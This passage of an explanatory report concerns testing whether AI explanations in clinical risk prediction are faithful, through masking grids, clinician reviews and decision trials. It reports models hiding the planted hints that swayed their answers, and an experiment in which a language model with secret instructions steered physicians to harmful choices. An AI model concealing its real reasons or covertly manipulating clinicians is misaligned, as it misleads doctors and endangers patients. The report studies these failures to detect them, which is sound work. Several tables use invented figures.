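Young considers both readings defensible. For a clinical rationale, the stricter reading is closer to faithfulness. The models had changed their answers to match the hint, so a rationale that presents the answer as the result of independent analysis leaves out what probably decided it. But Claude's labels may be wrong in individual cases, and Young had no human labels to check them against. The best approach is to record whether the rationale mentions the hint and, as a second label, whether it gives the hint as a reason, then have two people label a sample by the same written rules.

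These results also make older figures harder to compare. The phrase search that Afolabi and colleagues used on medical exam questions missed subtler mentions of a hint. Because it resembles Young's first classifier, it may also have counted passing mentions that a stricter judge would reject.

### Running a grid of protocols

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that no single metric is sufficient for every task. Some researchers already repeat their tests under several protocols. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes one deletion test with three replacement rules, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation. A hospital can do the same on a small scale:

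1. List the choices that have more than one defensible setting, and exclude the rest with a written reason. A body-mass index of zero, for example, is not defensible.
2. Pick two or three settings for each choice, preferably with different weaknesses, and name one combination as the main protocol before seeing any results.
3. Run every combination on the same patients, with a separate random baseline for each.
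4. Report the lowest and highest results and every reversal in ranking.
5. Claim only what holds in every combination.

The table below uses invented figures to compare three rankings of the evidence units for Model A, the running example's tabular model: SHAP, LIME, and the ranking obtained by masking one unit at a time. It compares them under three replacement rules and at two list lengths. Each figure is the average fall in predicted risk, in percentage points, over 500 patients. We assume that chance accounts for less than half a point of any difference.

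| Replacement | Items masked | SHAP | One at a time | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training median | 3 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Training median | 5 | 18 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| Other patients' values | 3 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Other patients' values | 5 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| "Unknown" | 3 | 17 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| "Unknown" | 5 | 22 | 21 | 17 | 14 |

The evaluator can report that SHAP beats both the random baseline and LIME in all six rows, with a margin of 5 to 9 points over random. The order of SHAP and one-at-a-time masking varies by row, so the grid doesn't show which is more faithful. LIME beats random in four rows and loses to it in two, and an evaluator who had run only the "unknown" rows would have approved LIME.

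LIME's four wins out of six shouldn't count as a majority in its favor, because the rows share the same patients and model and so aren't independent. Adding more rows with similar rules could produce any majority. It is more useful to ask why LIME fails only with other patients' values. One possible reason is that LIME gives more weight to tests whose absence affects the prediction. Masking a test's result while leaving the test in the record would check this.

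A grid for a language model costs more but is still affordable. Palacios and colleagues estimate that Cedar's five calls cost about 10 cents per patient, or 2 cents each. For Model C, testing one set of cited items and 20 random sets under two replacement rules and two list lengths would take 84 masked runs per patient. At that price, 500 patients would cost roughly $830. A random sample of 100 would cost about $170, but the confidence intervals would be a little more than twice as wide.

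## Running a clinical review

A masking test can show that an explanation describes the model accurately, but not that it makes medical sense. That judgment requires clinicians, who read and score a sample of explanations in a clinical review. The results depend heavily on who the reviewers are, which cases they see and what they know about each case.

### What clinicians can judge by reading

| Quality | Question for the reviewer | What the reviewer needs |
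|---|---|---|
| Medical soundness | Is each reason medically correct, and does it affect the risk in the stated direction? | The explanation |
| Completeness | Does it leave out a finding that a clinician would want to know about? | The explanation and the full record |
| Readability | Can you follow it in the time an appointment allows? | The explanation and a time limit |
| Usefulness | Would it help you decide what to do for this patient? | The explanation and a specific decision |

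Clinicians can't judge faithfulness by reading a rationale, because the text doesn't contain the evidence they would need. Suppose Model C's rationale for the example patient cites her HbA1c, her body-mass index and her mother's diabetes. A doctor can confirm that all three are risk factors. With the full record, the doctor may also notice that the rationale leaves out six months of prednisone. But neither the rationale nor the record shows that, in the concept test, the prednisone affected the prediction much more than the mother's diabetes did.

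A usefulness rating has limits too, because it is an opinion about what would help. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not significantly increase adherence to the AI's suggestions.

Many researchers skip clinical review. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 62 studies published between 2018 and 2025. Only 18 reported validation through physician feedback, usability testing or a pilot deployment. Abbas, Jeong and Lee call their paper a meta-analysis, but the studies differed too much to pool, so the figure describes common practice, not the effect of explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study using SHAP, LIME or a similar method that had comprehensively validated its explanations with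 clinicians.

In cancer imaging, by contrast, 104 of 193 studies relied mainly on expert feedback and assessed whether the explanations matched the experts' own reasoning, according to *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*. This measures plausibility, so researchers can consult clinicians often and still know little about faithfulness.

### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers should resemble the people who will use the explanations and should not have helped build the system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Even the most rigorous of these, which randomly assigned 118 participants to three kinds of explanation, used participants who were not experts.

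Afolabi and colleagues tested how much expertise matters. They had three language models each answer 30 medical questions from the r/AskDocs forum. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated all 90 answers, in random order and without knowing which model had written which. The two groups answered different rating questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
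|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay readers: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay readers: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay readers: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the lay readers trusted all three models about equally. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay readers found the models comparably good, but those readers rated ChatGPT 0.71 higher than Gemini on actionability. Lay trust was almost unrelated to the physicians' accuracy ratings of the same answers for ChatGPT and Claude (correlations of 0.03 and 0.12), while the correlation for Gemini was 0.47. Patients are the right people to judge whether a text written for them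 is readable, but physicians are still needed to judge whether it is sound.

The physicians' ratings were also less reliable than they might seem. Afolabi and colleagues call the intraclass correlation of 0.49 moderate, but it describes the average of five physicians' ratings. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so the reliability of a single physician was about 0.16. At that level, a review would need about 21 physicians to reach 0.80. Few hospitals could arrange that, so it makes more sense to ask narrower questions. "Is any stated reason medically wrong?" should produce more agreement than "How accurate is this, from 1 to 5?"

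Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but none of the questions could test that, because the models wrote short answers to forum posts and the prompt didn't ask for reasons. Physicians rated ChatGPT highest, yet it disclosed planted hints far less often than Claude in the same researchers' exam experiment. The tasks were different, but these results don't suggest that physicians' ratings identify the model that is more open about what influenced its answers.

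### Sampling correct and wrong predictions

A review can test whether readers notice wrong predictions only if it includes some, and a random sample may contain very few. With a model that is right 90% of the time, 60 random cases would include about six errors. The evaluator can instead sample from four groups, based on whether the model predicted the outcome and whether it happened. The evaluator then needs to reweight the results to represent the clinic's usual patients.

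A predicted risk of 30% isn't wrong just because the patient stays healthy, so the evaluator also has to decide which risk estimates count as wrong. They can apply the clinic's treatment cut-off, or pick cases where the prediction was far from what happened, such as a risk above 60% for a patient who didn't have the outcome or below 5% for one who did.

Palacios and colleagues sampled from all four groups for their review of Cedar. Two pediatric endocrinologists each read the same 63 cases of type 2 diabetes, of which Cedar had predicted 31 incorrectly. They saw Cedar's table of cited values and its reasoning, but not its probability, the outcome or whether Cedar was right. For each case, they named the prediction that the rationale supported and rated the rationale's usefulness from 1 to 5.

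### Working out kappa

The two specialists named the same prediction in 57 of the 63 cases, or 90.5%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each had answered "yes" for half the cases at random, both would have said "yes" 25% of the time and "no" 25% of the time, so they would have agreed on 50%. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

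kappa = (0.905 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.81

The specialists achieved 81% of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 63 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 95%.

The same 90.5% agreement would be less impressive in an unbalanced sample. If both specialists had said "yes" in 90% of cases, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.47. This is another reason to sample from all four groups.

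At least two people should rate a shared set of cases, and the evaluator should calculate kappa before they discuss their differences. If there isn't time for two people to rate every case, a random subset will do. But kappa's confidence interval widens quickly as the subset shrinks. With 20 cases and the same agreement, it would be almost twice as wide.

### Agreement on wrong predictions

A high kappa shows that the specialists read the rationales the same way, but they could both be misled. On 29 of Cedar's 31 errors, at least one specialist named the same wrong prediction. The published figures imply this breakdown:

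| Specialists who named Cedar's prediction | Cedar correct (32 cases) | Cedar wrong (31 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 24 |
| One | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

Palacios and colleagues are very nearly right to conclude that readers cannot detect Cedar's errors from its rationales. If a hospital flagged every case where either specialist disagreed with Cedar, it would catch 7 of the 31 errors and wrongly flag 2 of the 32 correct predictions. The difference between those rates could be due to chance.

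Even if the difference were real, it would have little practical use. Individual specialists named Cedar's prediction 95% of the time when it was correct and 85% of the time when it was wrong. If a model with the same pattern were wrong for 20% of a clinic's patients, about 18% of the predictions a specialist agreed with would still be wrong.

The wording of the question probably made the errors look harder to detect. The specialists named the prediction that the rationale supported, so one who found the reasoning weak could still have given Cedar's answer. The direction labels in Cedar's tables also reveal much of the prediction without the probability. A better review would ask separately which prediction the rationale supports and whether the reviewer believes it.

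Some of these errors may have been impossible to spot. In a separate sample, Palacios and colleagues traced 28 of the 33 errors they could classify to Cedar's tendency to repeat the patient's last known state. A specialist with the full record might have made the same mistake, but this review doesn't test this because the specialists saw only the evidence Cedar cited.

Both specialists also co-authored the study, and one helped define the outcomes Cedar predicts. Hiding the answers limits the effect of their involvement on their predictions, but not on their usefulness ratings, which averaged 4.68 for one specialist and 3.95 for the other. The specialists largely agreed on what the rationales meant and differed more on how much the rationales would help.

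### Blinding reviewers to the model and the outcome

Reviewers who know how a case turned out may judge the reasoning by the result. *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (December 2025) illustrates this problem. The researchers trained small language models to predict diseases at a patient's next hospital visit, with reasoning based on paths in a medical knowledge graph. A professor of medicine and an MD/PhD student compared one model's reasoning before and after training. Across 115 cases, they preferred the trained model's reasoning 96.5% of the time for clarity, 94.8% for covering the relevant evidence and 98.3% for correctness.

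The researchers hid which model had written each text but showed the reviewers the true outcome. On the test data, the trained model was right about 85% of the time and the untrained one 47%, so the reviewers must often have known that only one of the two answers was correct. The paper also calls the trained model "Model A" and doesn't mention shuffling the order. If the trained model was always shown as A, the reviewers could soon have learned to recognize it.

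The untrained model was also a weak baseline, since the reviewers found its reasoning repetitive and sometimes illogical. The researchers had a better comparison available in a version they had trained without the knowledge graph, which was slightly more accurate (86%) but had a lower AUROC (0.66 versus 0.70). Comparing the outputs of the two trained versions would have shown whether the graph improved the rationales.

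The high ratings are also unsurprising given how the researchers produced the training examples. They gave GPT-4o the true outcome and told it to write rationales as if it didn't know the answer and never to mention it. They then kept only the rationales that reached the right conclusion, so the smaller models learned from arguments for answers already known to be correct. The smaller models don't receive the outcome when they make new predictions, but clinicians' approval of this style of argument is poor evidence that the stated reasons drive those predictions.

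The ratings also did not show that the model would work elsewhere. The researchers tested it without further training on 36,611 people with type 2 diabetes from Emory Healthcare, predicting cardiovascular disease within a year. The AUROC was 0.52 or 0.53, depending on the amount of training data, so the model ranked patients barely better than chance. The paper emphasizes that accuracy rose from 40% to as much as 77%, but its precision-recall figures suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of these patients had the outcome, so answering "no" for everyone would have been about as accurate. The clinicians reviewed no cases from this second dataset.

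The paper also leaves unclear how closely the two reviewers agreed. It reports that both rated a shared set of 55 cases, but it has unfilled symbols where the three kappa values should be. The professor reviewed 65 cases and the student 50, which already adds up to 115 with no overlap, so either the shared ratings were additional or one of the figures is wrong.

### Deciding whether to show the full record

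Reviewers need the full record to judge whether an explanation is complete, but reading it takes time and leads them to form their own view of the patient. This makes it harder to tell what they learned from the explanation. One solution is to split the review into two stages. Reviewers first see only the explanation and rate its soundness and readability. The software then locks those answers and opens the record for a random third of the cases, so reviewers can check for omissions and false statements.

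In the pilot study of EviGen, which selects evidence before writing a rationale, Li and colleagues gave seven medical students explanations for 20 patients in three formats: EviGen's full rationale, an ordinary language-model explanation, and EviGen's selected evidence without written reasoning. The students had no access to the patients' records, so they could not check the predictions or quotations and had to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations genuine.

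Li and colleagues argue that this put EviGen at a disadvantage by hiding its greater accuracy and more reliable quotations. They may be right about the comparison between formats, but hiding this information also means we can't tell from the ratings whether a reader would notice a faulty rationale. Many of EviGen's rationales failed the automated check.

The students completed a 30-question survey for each format, with answers from 1 to 5:

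| Theme (number of questions) | EviGen | Ordinary explanation | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (14) | 3.85 | 4.13 | 2.60 |
| Informativeness (3) | 3.29 | 2.86 | 3.10 |
| Actionability (6) | 3.76 | 3.19 | 2.74 |
| Trust (6) | 3.12 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| Engagement (1) | 3.43 | 3.43 | 2.14 |
| Published overall score | 3.49 | 3.34 | 2.71 |

Six of the seven students preferred EviGen, but its lead in the overall score depends heavily on how the questions are weighted. The score gives each theme equal weight, so the single engagement question counts as much as all 14 usability questions together. If all 30 questions count equally, EviGen scores 3.62 and the ordinary explanation scores 3.59, which shrinks the gap from 0.15 to 0.03. An evaluator should choose the weights in advance or report only a separate score for each theme.

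The survey also named the system in each question, so the students could probably tell which one the researchers had built. Li and colleagues describe the pilot as preliminary and are arranging a larger study with licensed clinicians.

For a hospital's own review, a short questionnaire is likely to work better than 30 general questions. The evaluator can start with the clinicians' rating scales in CLIX-M and add yes-or-no questions about false statements and omissions, with an example of each. Displaying every explanation in the same layout also helps, since clinicians in the Leeds hip replacement study seemed to respond to the display as well as the content.

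### Planting false rationales

High ratings are hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows that reviewers would rate a bad rationale poorly. The evaluator can test this by including some deliberately faulty rationales. The evaluator should tell reviewers that some rationales are faulty, but not which ones or how many.

Li and colleagues' method would suit this purpose. To train EviGen's error checker, they had GPT-4o-mini alter single reasoning steps to introduce one of five types of error. Subtle errors make the best test. In one of their examples, a rationale mentioned "declining exercise tolerance" when the quoted note described only changes in weight. The checker flagged the claim, but a busy reader could easily accept it because both findings are common in heart failure.

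These invented results come from a review with 60 genuine rationales and 30 planted ones:

| Rationale | Example for the running patient | Flagged without the record | Flagged with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (60) | "Her HbA1c of 6.2% raises her risk" | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong direction (10) | "Her BMI of 33 lowers her risk" | 9 | 9 |
| False value (10) | "Her fasting glucose of 124 raises her risk" (the record shows 113) | 2 | 8 |
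| Unused reason (10) | "Her mother's diabetes is the main reason for her risk" | 2 | 2 |

Reviewers flag 15% of the genuine rationales by mistake. Detection rates should be read against this false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flagged everything would also detect every flaw. Reviewers reliably notice a reason that points the wrong way, and they notice most false values once they have the patient's record. But with or without the record, they flag unused reasons, which are true facts about the patient that hardly affect the prediction, about as often as genuine ones. The evaluator needs masking results to identify these facts and create the test rationales that cite them.

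An evaluator who already has masking results can also run a version with no invented text. Reviewers rate two groups of genuine rationales, one that passed the masking test and one that failed, without knowing which is which. If both groups get similar ratings, the hospital shouldn't treat clinicians' approval as a sign of faithfulness for that model.

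## Measuring how explanations change clinical decisions

To find out whether an explanation changes clinicians' decisions, an evaluator has to run a trial in which they make decisions about patients, because a clinical review records only their opinions of the explanation.

### How an unfaithful rationale can do harm

Suppose the prednisone prescription in the example patient's record belongs to someone else. Removing it in the concept test lowered Model C's predicted risk by 7 points, so the estimate should have been about 23% instead of 30%. A faithful rationale would mention the prescription, so a doctor who knew that she had never taken steroids could discount the estimate. Model C's rationale cites her mother's diabetes instead. The doctor confirms that the mother has diabetes, finds nothing wrong and accepts the 30%. The same mistake would change whether the clinic offered its prevention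 programme, which has a 20% cut-off, to a patient whose risk came out at 25% instead of 18%.

According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained important errors.

An unfaithful rationale can also hide a shortcut, such as reliance on patient ID numbers or, as in the exam experiments, on a planted hint. This is a risk even while the model's predictions are correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* compares such a model to a student who answers a case correctly but misses the subtle finding on the heart tracing that decided it. The student will fail when the pattern changes, and the model may too.

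### A trial with four conditions

The trial would compare decisions made with no AI, with the prediction alone, with the prediction and a faithful rationale, and with the prediction and an unfaithful one. It could work like this:

1. Take past patients' records and add a fault to half of them, such as another patient's prescription, that moves the model's estimate across the clinic's cut-off. The estimate from the unaltered record is the reference. The case notes must contain enough information for a clinician to discover the fault.
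2. Prepare two rationales for each case, equal in length and layout, that a separate group of clinicians finds equally convincing. Masking tests should confirm that the reasons in one drive the prediction and that those in the other hardly affect it.
3. Show each clinician each case once, under a randomly chosen condition, so that nobody remembers a case from an earlier condition.
4. Record the decision, and score it separately for correct and wrong predictions.

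These invented results are the percentages of decisions that match the reference. The last column applies if the model is right for 80% of the clinic's patients.

| Condition | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| Prediction alone | 85% | 45% | 77% |
| Prediction and faithful rationale | 88% | 55% | 81% |
| Prediction and unfaithful rationale | 90% | 38% | 80% |

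The unfaithful rationale scores higher overall (last column) than no rationale, and almost as high as the faithful one. But when the prediction is wrong, clinicians who read the unfaithful rationale make the right decision 38% of the time, compared with 45% for those who see the prediction alone. Given these figures, the unfaithful rationale would score higher overall than no rationale for any model that is right more than 58% of the time.

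The number of wrong predictions limits how small a difference the trial can detect. Distinguishing 55% from 38% takes about 130 decisions on wrong predictions in each condition, and distinguishing 50% from 40% takes about 385. The trial would need somewhat more because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

### Trials that included explanations

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically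 significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10.

In 10 cases, He and colleagues falsified the explanation by shuffling which factor had which effect. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. But the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop could come from doctors reasonably losing confidence when the explanation made no sense.

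The false explanations were also poorly suited to testing the main danger. Experts had checked that they were medically implausible, but plausible explanations are the most likely to mislead. It is also unclear whether the genuine explanations were faithful. He and colleagues forced them to follow medical rules, which changed the explanations but not the dosing model. If the model had used a blood sugar result in a medically wrong way, the corrected explanation could have hidden the error. Because the experiment compared plausible explanations with implausible ones, it did not directly test the effect of faithfulness.

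An older and much larger trial tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without heatmaps. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

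| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. In *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jabbour told MDedge that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the predictions. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

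This direct evidence about explanations is discouraging because the heatmaps revealed the shortcut but didn't clearly help clinicians. It doesn't establish that the heatmaps were useless, since the 2.3-point difference between the two biased conditions has a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, and a gain of 7.2 points would have undone nearly two-thirds of the harm from the biased model. Clinicians also had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was using age, and a written reason such as "the patient is 84" might have been easier to question. The trial had no unfaithful explanations, so it can't show how much worse those would have been.

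For written answers, the best evidence comes from a study of a system that cites its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

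Chanda and colleagues then looked separately at cases where the physician was wrong and the system right, and cases where the physician was right and the system wrong:

| Physician's decision | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a correct answer when the system was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

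Physicians who thought a citation supported the system's answer were more likely to follow that answer, whether or not it was correct. The citations may not have caused this, since the study did not randomly assign supportive ones. A physician who already found the answer convincing might have read the sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The bottom row also contains only 48 decisions, too few for a precise estimate. A citation supports a medical claim but does not describe how the model reached its answer, so the study measured how convincing the evidence looked rather than the faithfulness of a rationale.

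### Following wrong AI advice

Physicians also follow wrong predictions that come with no explanation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

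In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was 0, but the physicians still gave ratings of 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

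Following the labels also left physicians with less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group would have done without the drug. A wrong risk prediction can go unnoticed for the same reason. If a clinic doesn't test patients whom a model rates as low-risk, it won't discover which of them the model rated wrongly.

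These experiments show how readily physicians accept a label, but not whether an explanation would have made their decisions better or worse. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the AI, so deferring to the labels may have been partly reasonable. A doctor assessing diabetes risk would have much more information.

An October 2026 experiment, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested persuasion more directly. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues had 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care make decisions about real, anonymized cases from that field. Each physician worked with the same language model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

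The misleading instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and cut the share of correct ones from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly less affected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

The arguments in these conversations were extremely unfaithful, since they concealed the instruction behind the advice. But the experiment changed the advice and the arguments together, so it can't show how much the arguments added. That would have required a third condition with the same harmful advice and no conversation. The 49% was also measured with a deliberately misleading model. A risk model whose rationale merely leaves something out would probably do less harm.

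Information about a model's track record may help people more than reasons for its predictions do. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing participants how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. Seeing the similar cases did not make participants feel that they understood the system better.

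The study tested performance information, not explanations, and its participants may not have been clinicians. Still, the approach would be easy to add to the four-condition trial. For the patient in the running example, the screen could show how many similar patients with a predicted risk near 30% went on to develop diabetes. The evaluator would have to define "similar" carefully, because a comparison that ignored steroid prescriptions would not reveal a fault in how the model uses them.

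### Why trust is the wrong target

In many studies of explanations, researchers ask clinicians how much they trust the AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten such studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. The studies that reported a number of participants had between 2 and 295, and all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

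Even if all ten had found an increase in trust, that alone would not show that explanations improve decisions. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians accept 70% of its predictions without an explanation and 90% with one, regardless of whether the predictions are right. With the explanation, they accept 72 correct predictions instead of 56, but also 18 wrong ones instead of 14. One in five accepted predictions is wrong either way, so the explanation hasn't helped clinicians distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. In a group of 100 patients for whom the model is right only 40% of the time, the same increase in trust would lead clinicians to accept 8 more correct predictions and 12 more wrong ones.

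Explanations can also affect trust and accuracy differently. In one of the reviewed studies, marks on X-rays helped physicians who weren't radiologists diagnose more accurately but had no meaningful effect on their confidence. In another, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

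Measuring clinicians' behavior shows whether their decisions improved only if the evaluator separates cases where the AI's advice was correct from cases where it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found higher self-reported trust or willingness to use AI in 28 studies and positive changes in clinicians' behavior in 11. These changes included fewer overrides and fewer second opinions, both of which are harmful when the AI is wrong.

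### Whether to require explanations

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that medicine should rely on validating a model's performance instead of explaining its individual predictions. They accept that explanations can help describe how a model behaves overall. But a clinician looking at one patient usually can't tell whether an explanation is sensible, and relies on intuition instead. A heatmap over a lung, for example, shows which region influenced the prediction but not which feature of that region mattered.

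Randomized trials are an alternative to explanations because they can measure whether patients do better. Doctors already prescribe some effective drugs without knowing how they work. An explanation that doesn't help clinicians recognize wrong predictions adds reading time and perhaps unjustified confidence. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call it "ersatz understanding" when users believe they understand a model better than they do.

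The biased-model trial supports this position, as do the small gains from explaining accurate models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

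Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that validation and explanation can be used together. A trial measures how a model performed on the patients enrolled in it. The model may later be used on different patients or changed data, or it may have learned an accidental pattern that the trial didn't expose. Someone has to notice these problems, and clinicians see the cases first. Developers can also use explanations to reject an implausible model before paying for a trial.

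Cinà and colleagues argue that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. A clinician can consider whether it makes sense for "glucose" or "body-mass index" to drive a prediction, whereas a pixel means nothing by itself. They also point out that medicine already treats complex tools differently from drugs. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need to understand how the machines can fail. Finally, they compare misusing explanations to misusing p-values, which calls for better training rather than abandoning statistics.

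Their point about images does limit what the heatmap trial can prove, and there is some evidence that explanations can work as they hope. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, although the benefit was not universal. But readable evidence is not always enough, as the specialists who shared most of Cedar's errors showed. A clinician can also judge whether glucose is a sensible reason for a prediction only if glucose really was the reason. The defence therefore depends on faithfulness tests that most clinical systems have not had.

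Validation is often missing too. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites an analysis of 521 FDA-authorized AI devices, only 22 of which had been tested in randomized trials. Dropping explanations in favor of validation would be a mistake if the validation were never done.

Patients' preferences depend on the question asked, so they don't settle the dispute. Hekler and Buettner describe a survey in which 57.8% of respondents were uncomfortable with an unexplainable AI system that was more than 98% accurate. But when members of a UK citizens' jury had to choose between accuracy and explanations in health care, 86% to 92% chose accuracy.

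The two sides disagree most about what a clinician can do with an explanation of one patient's prediction, and the four-condition trial would test that. If clinicians who read faithful rationales were no better at rejecting wrong predictions than those who saw the prediction alone, there would be little reason to require rationales in patient care. Developers and auditors could still use them to find shortcuts in the model. If the faithful rationales did help, a hospital would also need a way to act on what clinicians noticed. Mingels (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians for *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* and found that they had limited legal and organizational support for responding to an AI system's errors.
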